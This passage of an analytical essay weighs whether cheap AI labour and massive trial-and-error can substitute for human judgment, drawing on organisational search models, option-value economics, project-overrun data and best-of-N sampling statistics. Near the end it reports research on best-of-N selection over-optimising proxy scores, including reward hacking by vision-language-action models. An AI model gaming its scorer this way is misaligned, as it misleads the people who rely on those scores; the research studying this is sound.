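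*AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* takes a position between the two, arguing that AIs can greatly shorten the path from idea to result by writing code, running experiments and spotting anomalies, while people supply the taste. It accepts that learning which ideas are good is hard, because the evidence is sparse and arrives long after the idea. This seems the most defensible view of AIs with poor taste, and it fits the multiplier argument, since a researcher who gets results sooner can act on good ideas more often.

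### A rough map and trial and error

Management theorists have explored the same question with computer simulations, many of them based on the NK model from biology. *The formalization of organizational capabilities and learning* (Dosi, Faillo and colleagues, 2017) explains how it works. A firm makes N choices, usually yes or no, and the payoff of each depends on K of the others. Every combination of choices has a score, and the scores form a landscape in which neighbouring points differ by one choice. When K is zero, the landscape has a single peak, and a firm can reach it by changing one choice at a time and keeping each improvement. As K grows, the landscape becomes rugged, with many peaks, and the same method leaves the firm stuck on a nearby one.

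Gavetti and Levinthal (2000), in *Looking forward and looking backward*, gave their simulated firms a rough map of this landscape that covers only some of the choices. If the map covers three of ten choices, for example, a firm sees eight regions instead of 1,024 combinations, and each region's score is the average of the 128 combinations inside it. The firm picks the region with the highest score before trying any combination. It then searches inside that region by trial and error, changing one of the other seven choices at a time.

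Firms that used both methods came to dominate the population, especially on rugged landscapes, where firms that used only trial and error got stuck on low peaks. Even a crude map helped, because it started the firm in a region that was better on average. Trial and error mattered more when the map was cruder. Changing the map sometimes helped too, particularly when the landscape had changed, but the firm could lose what it had learned by experience under the old map. Levinthal's later *Mendel in the C Suite* (2017) treats Darwinian selection as the extreme case of learning from live trials, and describes an executive who, like these firms, uses both trials and reasoning.

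The simulation is good evidence that a rough map helps a firm that can make only small changes, one at a time. It is weaker evidence about a company with thousands of AI workers, because a company that could try all 1,024 combinations would need no map. Dosi and colleagues describe an earlier model of Levinthal's in which firms could also jump to completely new combinations. Even badly placed firms could eventually reach the highest peak in that model, as long as N, the number of choices, was not too large. With 40 choices, random jumps would have almost no chance of reaching it.

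The maps in the 2000 model were also correct on average, but real ones often aren't. Gavetti, Levinthal and Rivkin describe how Enron, the American energy company, expected the broadband capacity market to develop like its natural gas market, and the venture was a disaster. In their simulation, managers' experience helped only if they understood which features really made two industries alike, and following an analogy too strictly could hurt.

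In Csaszar and Levinthal's model, firms could search for a better map as well as better choices. In the short run, firms did best by ignoring the map's quality and improving their choices within it. Over longer periods, they did better by dividing their effort between the two. Over extremely long periods in a stable market, the division hardly mattered as long as they did some of each. A more accurate map could even make a firm do worse. If extra trials work like extra time, which is a loose comparison, they would first make rethinking the problem more worthwhile. With an enormous number of trials, the exact balance would hardly matter.

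Knudsen and Levinthal's *Two Faces of Search* (2007) separates two abilities that "judgment" can lump together. People have to construct their options, because they don't start with a complete list, and then evaluate them, which they do imperfectly. An AI could be very good at the first and poor at the second. But in the paper's simulations, imperfect evaluation could help, because a firm that sometimes accepted a worse option avoided settling too quickly on the nearest local optimum.

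### When judgment and prediction work together

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have made the best-known argument that AI raises the value of judgment. Their 2018 paper, *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, treats recent AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. They define judgment as working out how good or bad each outcome would be. A bank may predict how likely a credit card payment is to be fraudulent, but it still has to decide how bad refusing an honest customer is compared with paying a thief. A trial can play the same role as the prediction. The test rig shows how much each pump wears, but someone has to decide how much extra wear to accept for a lower price.

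In their model, a decision-maker chooses between a safe action and a risky one whose payoff depends on which of two situations holds. A prediction identifies the situation. Judgment takes time and reveals whether the risky action would pay off in a given situation. Without a prediction, the decision-maker may waste time thinking about a situation that never arises. If judgment is slow but still worth the time, better prediction makes it more valuable, because all the thinking goes to the situation that holds. If judgment is quick, the decision-maker can think through both situations in advance, and prediction and judgment become substitutes. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by the same economists, finds that better prediction raises the returns to some kinds of judgment and lowers the returns to others.

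This is narrower than the popular version of the argument. In an interview, Euchner and Agrawal's *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Agrawal makes the stronger claim that only people can weigh values and trade-offs. The 2018 model can't be evidence for that claim because it assumes that only people can exercise judgment. It also covers judging outcomes, but not choosing which experiments to run.

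A later model comes closer to research taste. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, describe a worker who improves a product step by step. In each round the worker spots a new opportunity with probability γ, and the process ends the first time the worker fails to see one. If each improvement brings a net gain of M, the whole process is worth:

V = γM / (1 − γ)

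With γ at 0.8 the process is worth 4M, and with γ at 0.9 it is worth 9M. If M is $1,000, being better at spotting opportunities adds $5,000. A tool that doubles M to $2,000 doubles that gain to $10,000. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that such tools replace skill in carrying out the work but always raise the value of spotting what to improve. This applies the multiplier argument to trials that run one after another. It assumes that the tool does not change γ, but they note that generative AI can also supply part of the judgment. The model therefore shows that spotting opportunities becomes more valuable, but not that people will do it.

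### Where checking is automatic

The argument for judgment is weakest where a computer can check the results. This is because, according to the 2018 paper, people can automate a decision when they can specify in advance what to do in each situation. A self-driving car needs excellent predictions about the road, but it is fairly easy to say what the car should do once it has them. Similarly, with a test suite or proof checker, people decide once what counts as success and can then run any number of trials without interpreting each result. The search can stop as soon as a candidate passes.

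Foresight can add little in this setting. If a mathematician had known which 9% of OpenAI's problems the model would make progress on, the company could have skipped about 90% of its attempts, but it would not have gained any more results.

The number of options matters even with a perfect checker. A proof checker can confirm a proof but gives little help in finding one, and a model with a good sense of which approach to try will need fewer attempts. Whether that sense justifies the extra resources depends on how much each attempt uses and how many successes are wanted.

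Agrawal and colleagues add in the 2025 paper that better tools may make full automation less attractive. Automating means fixing the judgment beforehand, and the more a tool can do, the greater the loss when the fixed rule leaves something out. For a program with a thorough test suite, the loss may be small. But if the pump company's rig tests only for sand, and the company builds whatever the rig ranks highest, the company will lose more to corrosion with each pump it sells.

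## The case that slow and irreversible trials set the limit

The cases for search and for judgment both depend on the pump company being able to run the trials it wants. Suppose its engineers suspect corrosion, which took six years to ruin a motor on an earlier job, and know of no quick test for it. AI workers can design a thousand new motors in a week, and a gifted engineer can pick the best twenty, but the company still has to wait six years to find out which ones last. On the strongest version of this view, slow trials limit much of science, engineering and business in the same way, and better ideas or taste speed up only the steps that were already quick.

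Luuk (2026) quantified this with a simulation in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. Agents search an NK landscape, as Gavetti and Levinthal's firms did, and at least nine in ten of the available ideas are useless. An agent's intelligence is the chance, β, that it picks the best available idea instead of one at random. If a share r of the ideas would help, the agent picks a helpful one with probability β + (1 − β)r. When helpful ideas are very rare, this is close to β, so an agent with a β of 0.9 can be at most nine times as fast as one with a β of 0.1.

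Each test takes the same time regardless of who chose it. An agent that always chose the best idea finished in 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, and in 902 when each took 100. Luuk's ratios imply that an agent choosing almost at random with one-unit tests would finish in roughly 740 to 810 units, sooner than the perfect chooser with 100-unit tests.

That comparison makes the view look somewhat stronger than it is. The slow and fast landscapes also differed in ruggedness, and the agents test one idea at a time, so the simulation leaves out parallel trials. Luuk also assumes that a cleverer agent cannot invent a quicker test, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether it can.

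### Amodei's limiting factors

The best-known list of what would hold back a very capable AI comes from Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He runs Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, who are not much use once the planes run out, and names five things that could run out in the same way:

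- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and people react at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, and even a much cleverer AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the duty not to harm anyone.
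- Physical laws, such as the speed of light.

Slowness and missing data count against search because they make trials hard to obtain. Complexity can count in its favor, since trials may be the only way to learn about a system too complex to forecast.

Amodei guesses that such an AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He doubts that it could fit 100 years into one, because experiments have a built-in delay and scientists must repeat them some minimum number of times. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. These views are consistent if working in parallel allows almost any number of projects but cannot make a single project much shorter.

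*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) reaches the same tenfold figure through Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about work that is only partly divisible. If 10% of research has to happen in sequence and any number of workers can share the other 90%, research can never go more than ten times faster. The 90% is an assumption, though. The paper treats a tenfold speed-up of the divisible part as plausible, which would make research as a whole about five times faster, the same gain as for senior researchers' decisions. It also places the sequential part in the chain of new ideas, whereas Amodei stresses experiments. If the paper is right about that, the limit it describes is one of judgment.

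Amodei holds a weaker version of the view. He thinks limits that are rigid at first will loosen as AI finds ways around them, except for physical laws. AI might learn from cell cultures what now requires live animals, help to build a bigger particle accelerator, or improve the way regulators run clinical trials. He also thinks a lack of ideas has held biology back. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes, a delay that slow experiments don't explain.

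He adds that the same few people make many of the big discoveries, which suggests skill more than lucky search. This is weaker evidence, since successful scientists also get better laboratories and more money. Still, it matters a great deal here that the limits set by slow trials can loosen over time. The six-year wait for corrosion is fixed over a two-year period, but somebody may well find a quick test for it within twenty years.

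### Five obstacles to a trial

Amodei's factors explain why progress as a whole might be slow. Asking what hinders the trial is more useful for judging whether search can replace foresight in a particular case.

A trial may take a long time even when many can run at once. Ageing takes decades, so testing a drug that slows it may also take decades unless researchers find a reliable early sign that it works. A laboratory can run a thousand experiments side by side, but if each round depends on the one before, five rounds of a year each take five years.

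A trial may use scarce material, money or people. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, describes this problem at Los Alamos, an American national laboratory. Particle accelerators have limited hours of beam time, telescopes have full schedules, and specimens need preparation and safety reviews. If AI makes proposals almost effortless to produce, more of them will compete for the same hours. DeBardeleben accepts that AI will also help choose among the proposals, but points out that reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made.

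Some trials cannot be undone. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. If planners built the road and then saw how much people missed the old forest, they could not restore it.

A trial can also change the system it tests, or warn an opponent. In September 1916 the British army sent a few dozen tanks, until then a secret weapon, into the Battle of the Somme. This showed the British how the machines performed, but it also revealed them to the Germans. A company that tries out a product in one town likewise reveals it to competitors.

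Finally, the situation may occur only once. The organisers of the Tokyo 2020 Olympics faced a pandemic that, as Saïd Business School notes, planners had not foreseen, and they could not hold a practice Games under the same conditions.

Many decisions involve several of these obstacles at once. Releasing a genetically modified organism may be irreversible and may change the ecosystem it enters, and the effects may take years to appear.

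### A trial against a forecaster

An example shows how each obstacle affects the choice between trying and predicting. A project is worth +100 if conditions turn out good, which has a probability of 0.6, and −100 if they are bad. Going ahead without first learning the conditions is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 on average.

A forecaster who is right 80% of the time, in good cases and bad, improves on this. If the company goes ahead only when the forecast is good, it enters 80% of the good cases and 20% of the bad ones, for an expected value of 0.48 × 100 − 0.08 × 100 = 40. Each percentage point of accuracy adds 1, and using a forecaster who is right only 60% of the time is no better than going ahead without a forecast.

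A reversible trial that reveals the conditions lets the company go ahead in every good case and no bad one. That is worth 60 minus the cost of the trial, so the trial is better than the forecaster when it costs less than 20. When no trial is possible, the company has only the forecaster to rely on.

A company can also combine the trial with the forecaster. Suppose the trial costs 20, which makes it worth only as much as the forecaster. The company can skip the trial when the forecast is good and pay for one only when the forecast is bad. Using both this way is worth about 43, because roughly a quarter of the projects the forecaster rejects are good.

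Scarce equipment raises the cost of a trial. Delay reduces the value of even a free trial. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a free trial that takes five years is worth about 37 today, less than the forecaster's 40. A free trial with no delay is worth 30 if it alerts a rival who then takes half the gain. If the only way to learn the conditions is to carry out a project that cannot be undone, no trial is possible.

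A one-time situation also weakens the case for using a forecaster. Nobody can know that a forecaster is right 80% of the time without a record of similar forecasts with known results. Where trials are impossible, that record is often missing too, and the company may unknowingly be paying for a forecaster who is right only 60% of the time.

### Waiting for the answer

Sometimes a company can learn the conditions by waiting. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of waiting, as did Henry. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument using a tract of land that its owner can develop in the first period, in the second, or never. Development is permanent, and the owner does not yet know how much the land will be worth developed or undeveloped, but will find out before the second period.

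One owner replaces the unknown values with their averages and picks whichever use looks better today. Another keeps the land as it is, learns the real values, and then picks. The difference between their results is the option value:

Option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

E means the average over all possible outcomes. The first term is the average payoff if the best choice is made for each outcome, and the second is the highest average payoff from a single choice made in advance, so the difference can never be negative. In the project example the terms are 60 and 20, so the ability to wait is worth 40. Fisher admits that he and generations of other cost-benefit analysts have used the averages anyway. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

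Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in a 1994 book, and Fisher shows that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives the standard example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. With interest at 10%, the expected sales from building now are worth $1,100 today, a gain of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 today, even though the firm gives up a year's sales. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once.

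Under the theory, an irreversible choice can still be right, but it has to clear a higher bar when waiting would provide new information. OECD's *Quasi-option value* stresses that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. Pindyck adds that some firms cannot wait, for example because a lease is about to expire or a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. Waiting may also do permanent damage. The OECD chapter points out that spending to prevent global warming may be irreversible, but so may the warming that happens while governments wait for better science.

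Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, make the distinction that matters most for cheap AI labour, between information that comes from outside a project and information that only the project can produce. Biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants while the forest stands. More labour can speed up such research, so AI could shorten the wait. But nobody can be sure that a structure off the California coast holds enough oil without drilling, and this strengthens the case for drilling a little. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the rule of holding back can fail altogether when only the project can produce the information, and uses the release of genetically modified organisms as an illustration.

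Fisher and Hanemann thought that the first kind was more common in environmental decisions. If that is also true elsewhere, slow and irreversible trials limit AI less than they appear to, since much of the learning can happen before anyone commits. But their examples are about land and wildlife, and nobody seems to have counted how often each kind occurs in business or engineering.

There is little evidence on the size of the effect. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports a laboratory experiment in which people who expected more information later made less irreversible choices, as the theory predicts. A study of Costa Rican forests, described in the OECD chapter, found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but that the option value mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value benefits to other countries.

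### Four ways around the obstacles

People who are hopeful about search mainly reply that one could split the decision into reversible stages, build in modules, release to a small group first, or simulate. None of these deals with all five obstacles.

| Obstacle | Stages | Modules | Small release | Simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes calendar time | Ends bad projects sooner | Later units learn from early ones | Slow effects stay slow | Quick, if accurate |
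| Uses scarce resources | Commits less at first | Cheaper with repetition | Uses less | Saves them for the best options |
| Cannot be undone | Works until the point of no return | Limits a mistake to a few units | Fails if the effect spreads | Avoids the problem |
| Changes the system or warns an opponent | Gives rivals more notice | Gives rivals more notice | Reveals the plan | Can stay secret |
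| Occurs only once | Little help | Helps if the parts repeat | No help | Hard to check |

Staging a project applies the method of the exploratory oil well more generally. The company spends a little, looks at the result, and decides whether to spend more. This works well when the early stages are informative and useful in themselves, but badly when the project is worthless until it is finished. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large projects, gives the example of a nuclear reactor that is 95% complete, in an article excerpted in Acquisition Talk's *Flyvbjerg forcefully explains why megaprojects should be more modular* (2021).

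Flyvbjerg's remedy is to build large things out of many small, identical units, so that each unit is a trial for the next. A school-building programme in Nepal that he helped to design repeated the same buildings district by district and finished years ahead of schedule, according to *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021). Madrid extended its metro with one standard station design. At Japan's Monju reactor, by contrast, engineers did everything once and kept finding extra work as they learned more.

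Short projects are also exposed to fewer surprises. Saïd Business School calculates that if a major pandemic comes once a century, a project that takes 10 to 15 years has a 10–15% chance of running into one, and a three-year project has a 3% chance.

The largest body of evidence comes from *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026), which compares the final costs of 11,011 projects in 126 countries with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. Solar farms overran by 1% on average, nuclear power stations by 120% and nuclear waste stores by 233%. The four types the paper classes as fully modular (solar, wind, power lines and pipelines) overran by 12% on average, and the other nineteen by 54%.

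That gap probably overstates what modules achieve. There is no accepted way to measure modularity, so Flyvbjerg and colleagues chose the four project types with the lowest overruns in their own ranking, and the modular group was bound to do better. Just over half of the projects in the non-modular group are IT projects, which overran by 73%. The rest of that group overran by about 33%. The IT figure is also a problem for the case for search, because trials are cheapest in software.

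The data also measure whether a project kept to its budget, but give little evidence about whether it was the right project. A solar farm can be built exactly on budget where nobody needs the power. Modules make such a mistake cheaper to discover, because it can be found after the first few panels, but somebody still has to notice it. Flyvbjerg also accepts that many large projects, such as bridges and power plants, may never be completely modular.

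Releasing something to a small group first limits the damage from a mistake and uses few resources, which is why software companies like it. It does not help with effects that take years to appear. It also relies on the effects staying inside the group, and a genetically modified plant that breeds with its wild relatives spreads its genes beyond the test field. Against an opponent, a small release may be the worst option because it gives away the surprise for a small gain, as the first use of tanks in 1916 suggests.

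Simulation looks like the strongest reply, since simulated trials can be quick, private and harmless. DeBardeleben agrees that a good simulation can rule out many candidates before anyone uses scarce beam time. But researchers have to check a simulation against measurements of the real thing, so it works best where people have already run many trials. A simulation of the pump motors would need data on how those metals corrode in that water over several years. The company may not need to wait if it has such data, but without it the accuracy of the simulation's forecast is unknown.

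Flyvbjerg also argues that most situations that seem to occur only once don't. Planners tend to see their own project as more unusual than it is, which *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) calls uniqueness bias, and so they learn little from other people's projects. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), Flyvbjerg recommends reference class forecasting, which predicts a project's cost from what happened to similar projects and ignores the planners' own account of it. This is still a forecast, but it draws on trials that other people have already run.

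The Olympics show how far past cases can guide a one-off decision. Each Games is a first for most of its organisers, but the 2026 data cover 21 Games, 16 of which ran more than 50% over budget. A city bidding for the Games can use that figure to set its budget. But those cases would have been little help to the Tokyo organisers in deciding how to hold the Games during a pandemic.

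## How much the best of many attempts improves on one

Where trials are possible, someone still has to decide how many to run. The pump company built ten designs because it could afford ten. With AI labour it might build a thousand. The extra 990 would help, but far less than a hundred times as much as the first ten. Simple probability gives a rough estimate of the gain.

### At least one success

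Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and so fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 1%, this gives the chances mentioned earlier, 63% for a hundred attempts and 87% for two hundred. Three hundred attempts raise the chance to 95%. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p attempts, so an AI that succeeds once in a thousand tries needs about 3,000.

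The formula greatly overestimates the success rate when tasks vary in difficulty. More attempts do not help on a problem the AI cannot solve, where p is zero. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, averages a 27% success rate per attempt on a set of 128 competition mathematics problems. By the formula, ten attempts at each problem should solve 96% of them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that they solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

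Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from adding a second model. Sharing the attempts between Llama and another small model, Gemma-7B, raised success by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the five points expected if the two failed independently. Similarly, all 175 systems that Iyengar looked at failed on the same 26 of the 500 real software problems in the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark.

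### The best of many

Often any single attempt gives a usable result, and the aim of making more is to get a better one. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 100 is 2.5 above it, the best of 1,000 is 3.2, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9.

Each tenfold increase in attempts improves the best result by less than the one before. The average best of N never exceeds √(2 ln N), which grows very slowly. This is a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to study best-of-N. Doubling the gain from 100 attempts would take about two million attempts. Extra attempts remain much more useful where a few options are worth far more than the rest, as with start-ups.

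These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but attempts by one AI usually have something in common, such as a favourite approach or the same misreading of the task. If the quality of any two attempts correlates at ρ, the part of quality that all the attempts share accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance, and the part that differs between them accounts for 1 − ρ. Picking the best attempt can exploit only the part that differs. The gain is proportional to that part's standard deviation, so it is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.5, the best of 100 attempts is 1.8 SD above the mean, about as good as the best of 16 independent ones.

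The figures also assume a selector that always recognises the best attempt. Suppose instead that its scores correlate with true quality at r, the score's predictive validity. An attempt whose score is 1 SD above average is then, on average, r SD above average in quality. The winner among 100 has a score about 2.5 SD above average, so its quality is only 2.5r above. Putting this together, with M for the average best of N independent attempts and r measured among the attempts themselves:

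Gain in SD = r × √(1 − ρ) × M

| Independent attempts | Perfect selector | r = 0.7 | r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.70 | 1.93 |

A selector with an r of 0.7 gains more from 100 attempts (1.76) than one with an r of 0.5 gains from 1,000 (1.62). The weaker selector would need about 2,600 attempts to match that. When a company's test is poor, as it often is in screening drug compounds, improving the test can help far more than running it more often.

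*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) scored predictive models built by AI agents on AUC, a measure of how well a model separates two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Keeping the best of three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081, and keeping the best of ten raised it by 0.0136. The second gain is 1.7 times the first, close to the ratio of about 1.8 that the normal curve predicts. Selection was nearly perfect because the scores the agents could see ranked the models almost exactly as the hidden test did. Even so, the gains were small, and the main benefit of the extra attempts was protection against an unlucky one.

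### Scoring every step, or only the end

So far each attempt has been a single random draw. Long projects involve many decisions in a row, and how often someone can check those decisions matters more than how few resources each attempt uses.

Suppose a project takes twenty successive decisions, each with two options, and only one of the 2^20 (1,048,576) possible combinations works. If only the finished project can be scored, a search may have to try them all. If a test after each decision shows whether it was right, the search needs at most two tries per decision, or 40 in total. With a test only after every fifth decision, the search has four groups of 32 combinations to try, so it needs at most 128 tries.

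The checks have to be accurate, though. If each one picks the right option 90% of the time, all twenty decisions come out right only 12% of the time. With 99% accuracy, all twenty come out right 82% of the time.

Checking step by step also takes time, because each step has to wait for the one before. Suppose a program used to work and now fails, and one of its last 1,024 versions introduced the fault. A programmer who tests the middle version learns which half contains the faulty version, and ten such tests in a row will identify it. Running all the tests at once would take 1,023, one for every version except the last, which is already known to fail. Two rounds of simultaneous tests would take 62: 31 to narrow the fault down to a block of 32 versions, and 31 more within the block.

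If each test took a month, the programmer could run 10 tests over ten months, 62 over two months, or 1,023 in one. Cheap parallel labour can therefore save time, but cutting the last month takes 961 more tests. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the same problem for research as a whole, arguing that forecasts of an explosion in technology need to account for how quickly people learn to use growing amounts of research effort at once, as well as how quickly the amount grows.

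### A formal effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, worked out a mathematical version of this for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and collecting rewards. Their effective horizon is roughly how many moves ahead a program must search exhaustively before random play is good enough to judge the rest. Cotra uses the same term for a different quantity, the amount of thinking or acting behind each useful piece of training feedback.

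Take a game of T moves with A options at each. In the worst case, where one exact sequence wins, a program has to try about half of the A^T possible sequences. Laidlaw and colleagues studied a simpler method. From the current position, the program tries every sequence of k moves, finishes the game at random m times after each, and makes the opening move of whichever sequence has the best average score. Then it does the same from the next position. The total number of moves it plays is:

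T² × A^k × m = T² × A^H, where H = k + log_A(m)

The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives the program at least an even chance of finding the best way to play. When it is much smaller than T, the game is far easier than you would expect from its length.

H depends heavily on how the game awards points. If only one exact sequence earns anything, random play reveals almost nothing, and H is about as long as the game. If each right move earns a point, H is very short and hardly grows with the length of the game. H is just as short even if the player learns the total only at the end, because a right opening move still raises the average total.

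In the example of the twenty decisions, suppose instead that the finished project's score equals the number of right decisions. The team can run one baseline project and twenty variations, each with one decision changed, and compare the scores. Those 21 tries reveal every right choice, and all of them can run at once. A late result therefore does not by itself force the team to try a million paths. That need arises when the result gives no credit for being partly right. The shortcut requires each decision to add to the score independently, so it fails when decisions interact, as they do on Gavetti and Levinthal's rugged landscapes.

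Laidlaw and colleagues tested their measure, H, on 155 environments, mostly video games and grid puzzles. In about two-thirds of them, the move that looked best under random play was the best move. Their formula's predicted number of moves correlated at 0.81 with the number that PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, needed. For the first 50 moves of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. The formula then gives an upper limit of about 180 million moves, compared with about 10^25 in the worst case. PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million.

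The measure covers only environments without chance events, requires a complete map of the game, and doesn't account for a program's ability to apply what it learned in one position to similar ones. A business that takes ten years to succeed or fail has no such map, so the formula can't be used to calculate its effective horizon. The measure still suggests that it is useful to ask whether a half-right version of such a project would do visibly better than a wrong one.

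### Choosing harder on a flawed score

If a hundred identical pumps are measured with a wear gauge whose random errors have a standard deviation of 5%, the pump with the least recorded wear will look about 12.5% better than average, though it is no better. James Smith and Robert Winkler, two decision analysts, named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the option chosen because it looked best tends to be too high.

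The curse distorts the estimate of the winner's quality more than the choice of winner. If the errors are about equally large, the option with the highest score is still the best bet, and the remedy is to test it again before relying on its score. The problem is worse when bad options can fool the selector.

Iyengar worked out how much this matters for a selector that simply passes or fails each attempt, such as a test suite. Let τ be the chance that a good attempt passes and f the chance that a bad one does. The chance that any given attempt passes is then s = τp + f(1 − p). If the system submits a random attempt from among those that passed, it succeeds with probability:

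P = (τp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, the share of passing attempts that are good, doesn't depend on N. The second, the chance that at least one attempt passes, approaches 1 as N grows, so the product can't exceed the first factor. The table shows the results when 1% of attempts are good and every good one passes.

| Bad attempts that pass | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
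| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.6% | 63% | almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 61% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 44% | 50% |
| 1 in 20 | 7.7% | 17% | 17% |

The quality of the test hardly matters with ten attempts, but with a thousand it almost entirely determines the gain. Anyone planning to use cheap AI labour at scale should therefore expect to spend a good part of the savings on better tests. A proof checker is in the top row, which is a large part of why search does so well in mathematics.

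Wrong answers from better AIs are harder to detect because they are more convincing. On one set of programming problems, Iyengar found that basic tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early small model, and 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o. Collecting more judgments does not reliably help. On one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers convinced at least six of eight AI judges, and a majority vote of nine judgments did no better than a single judgment. On a set of difficult science questions, where the same wrong answer less often fooled several judges, using nine judgments raised success by 4.8 points when there were 64 attempts to choose from.

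Extra attempts can do harm when the system submits whichever attempt has the highest score, although in the table they only stop helping. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this harm in 2022 for models that score answers in place of people. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) cites their work as the standard account of how picking the best of N attempts over-optimises a proxy as N grows.

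Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain when it happens. Suppose right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. With a few attempts the average matters most, and the top score usually belongs to a right answer. With many attempts the extremes matter most, and sooner or later some wrong answer gets a freakishly high score. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly:

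n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in SDs)²) )

The number of attempts at which the wrong answers catch up depends heavily on the difference between the standard deviations. If the averages differ by 1, the wrong answers catch up after about 23 attempts when the standard deviations differ by 0.4, about 260 when they differ by 0.3, and about 270,000 when they differ by 0.2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that the selector's errors take over beyond roughly 64 to 256 attempts, which is a reasonable warning but can't be right for every selector.

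Yano and colleagues tested real scoring models on 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers' scores often varied more, so the dangerous pattern is common. They also devised a rule for stopping early. After at least 32 attempts, the system sorts the scores into a high group and a low group, treats the high group as the right answers, and stops once it estimates that it has passed n*. The rule improved accuracy and saved computing where extra attempts were doing harm, but it didn't improve accuracy elsewhere. Its assumption about the high group fails if the selector gives wrong answers higher scores on average.

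The same problem occurs in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, and found that as N grows, selection increasingly favours movements whose predicted scores are too high. Choosing randomly among several high-scoring movements, with higher scores more likely to be picked, helped a little, but no single degree of randomness was best throughout.

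Iyengar's method runs a small pilot in which people know which answers are right, estimates how often the selector errs, and then chooses the number of attempts, the models and the amount of checking. On new tasks it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tried fell short by 2.5 points or more in at least one case. For AI agents repairing software, the best plan was no selector with one attempt, a lenient selector with two, and a strict one with four or more. With only one attempt, a strict selector lowered success from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected good repairs and had no others to choose from.

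### What agents gain from extra attempts

These effects show up together when AI agents do long tasks. For *LoHoSearch*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 544 hard research questions from links between Wikipedia pages, each of which takes an agent dozens of steps of web searching to answer. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a fairly small model, 16 times on each question. A single attempt was right 9.3% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right for 38.3% of the questions. If all the questions had been equally hard, the formula would have given 79%.

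But a user needs one answer. When the system submitted the answer the model had expressed the most confidence in, it was right 24.6% of the time. The extra attempts could have added 29 points, and choosing by confidence gained about half of that. The model still outscored several stronger models that were given one attempt each, and of the other models tested, only GPT-5.5 did better with a single attempt, at 34.7%.

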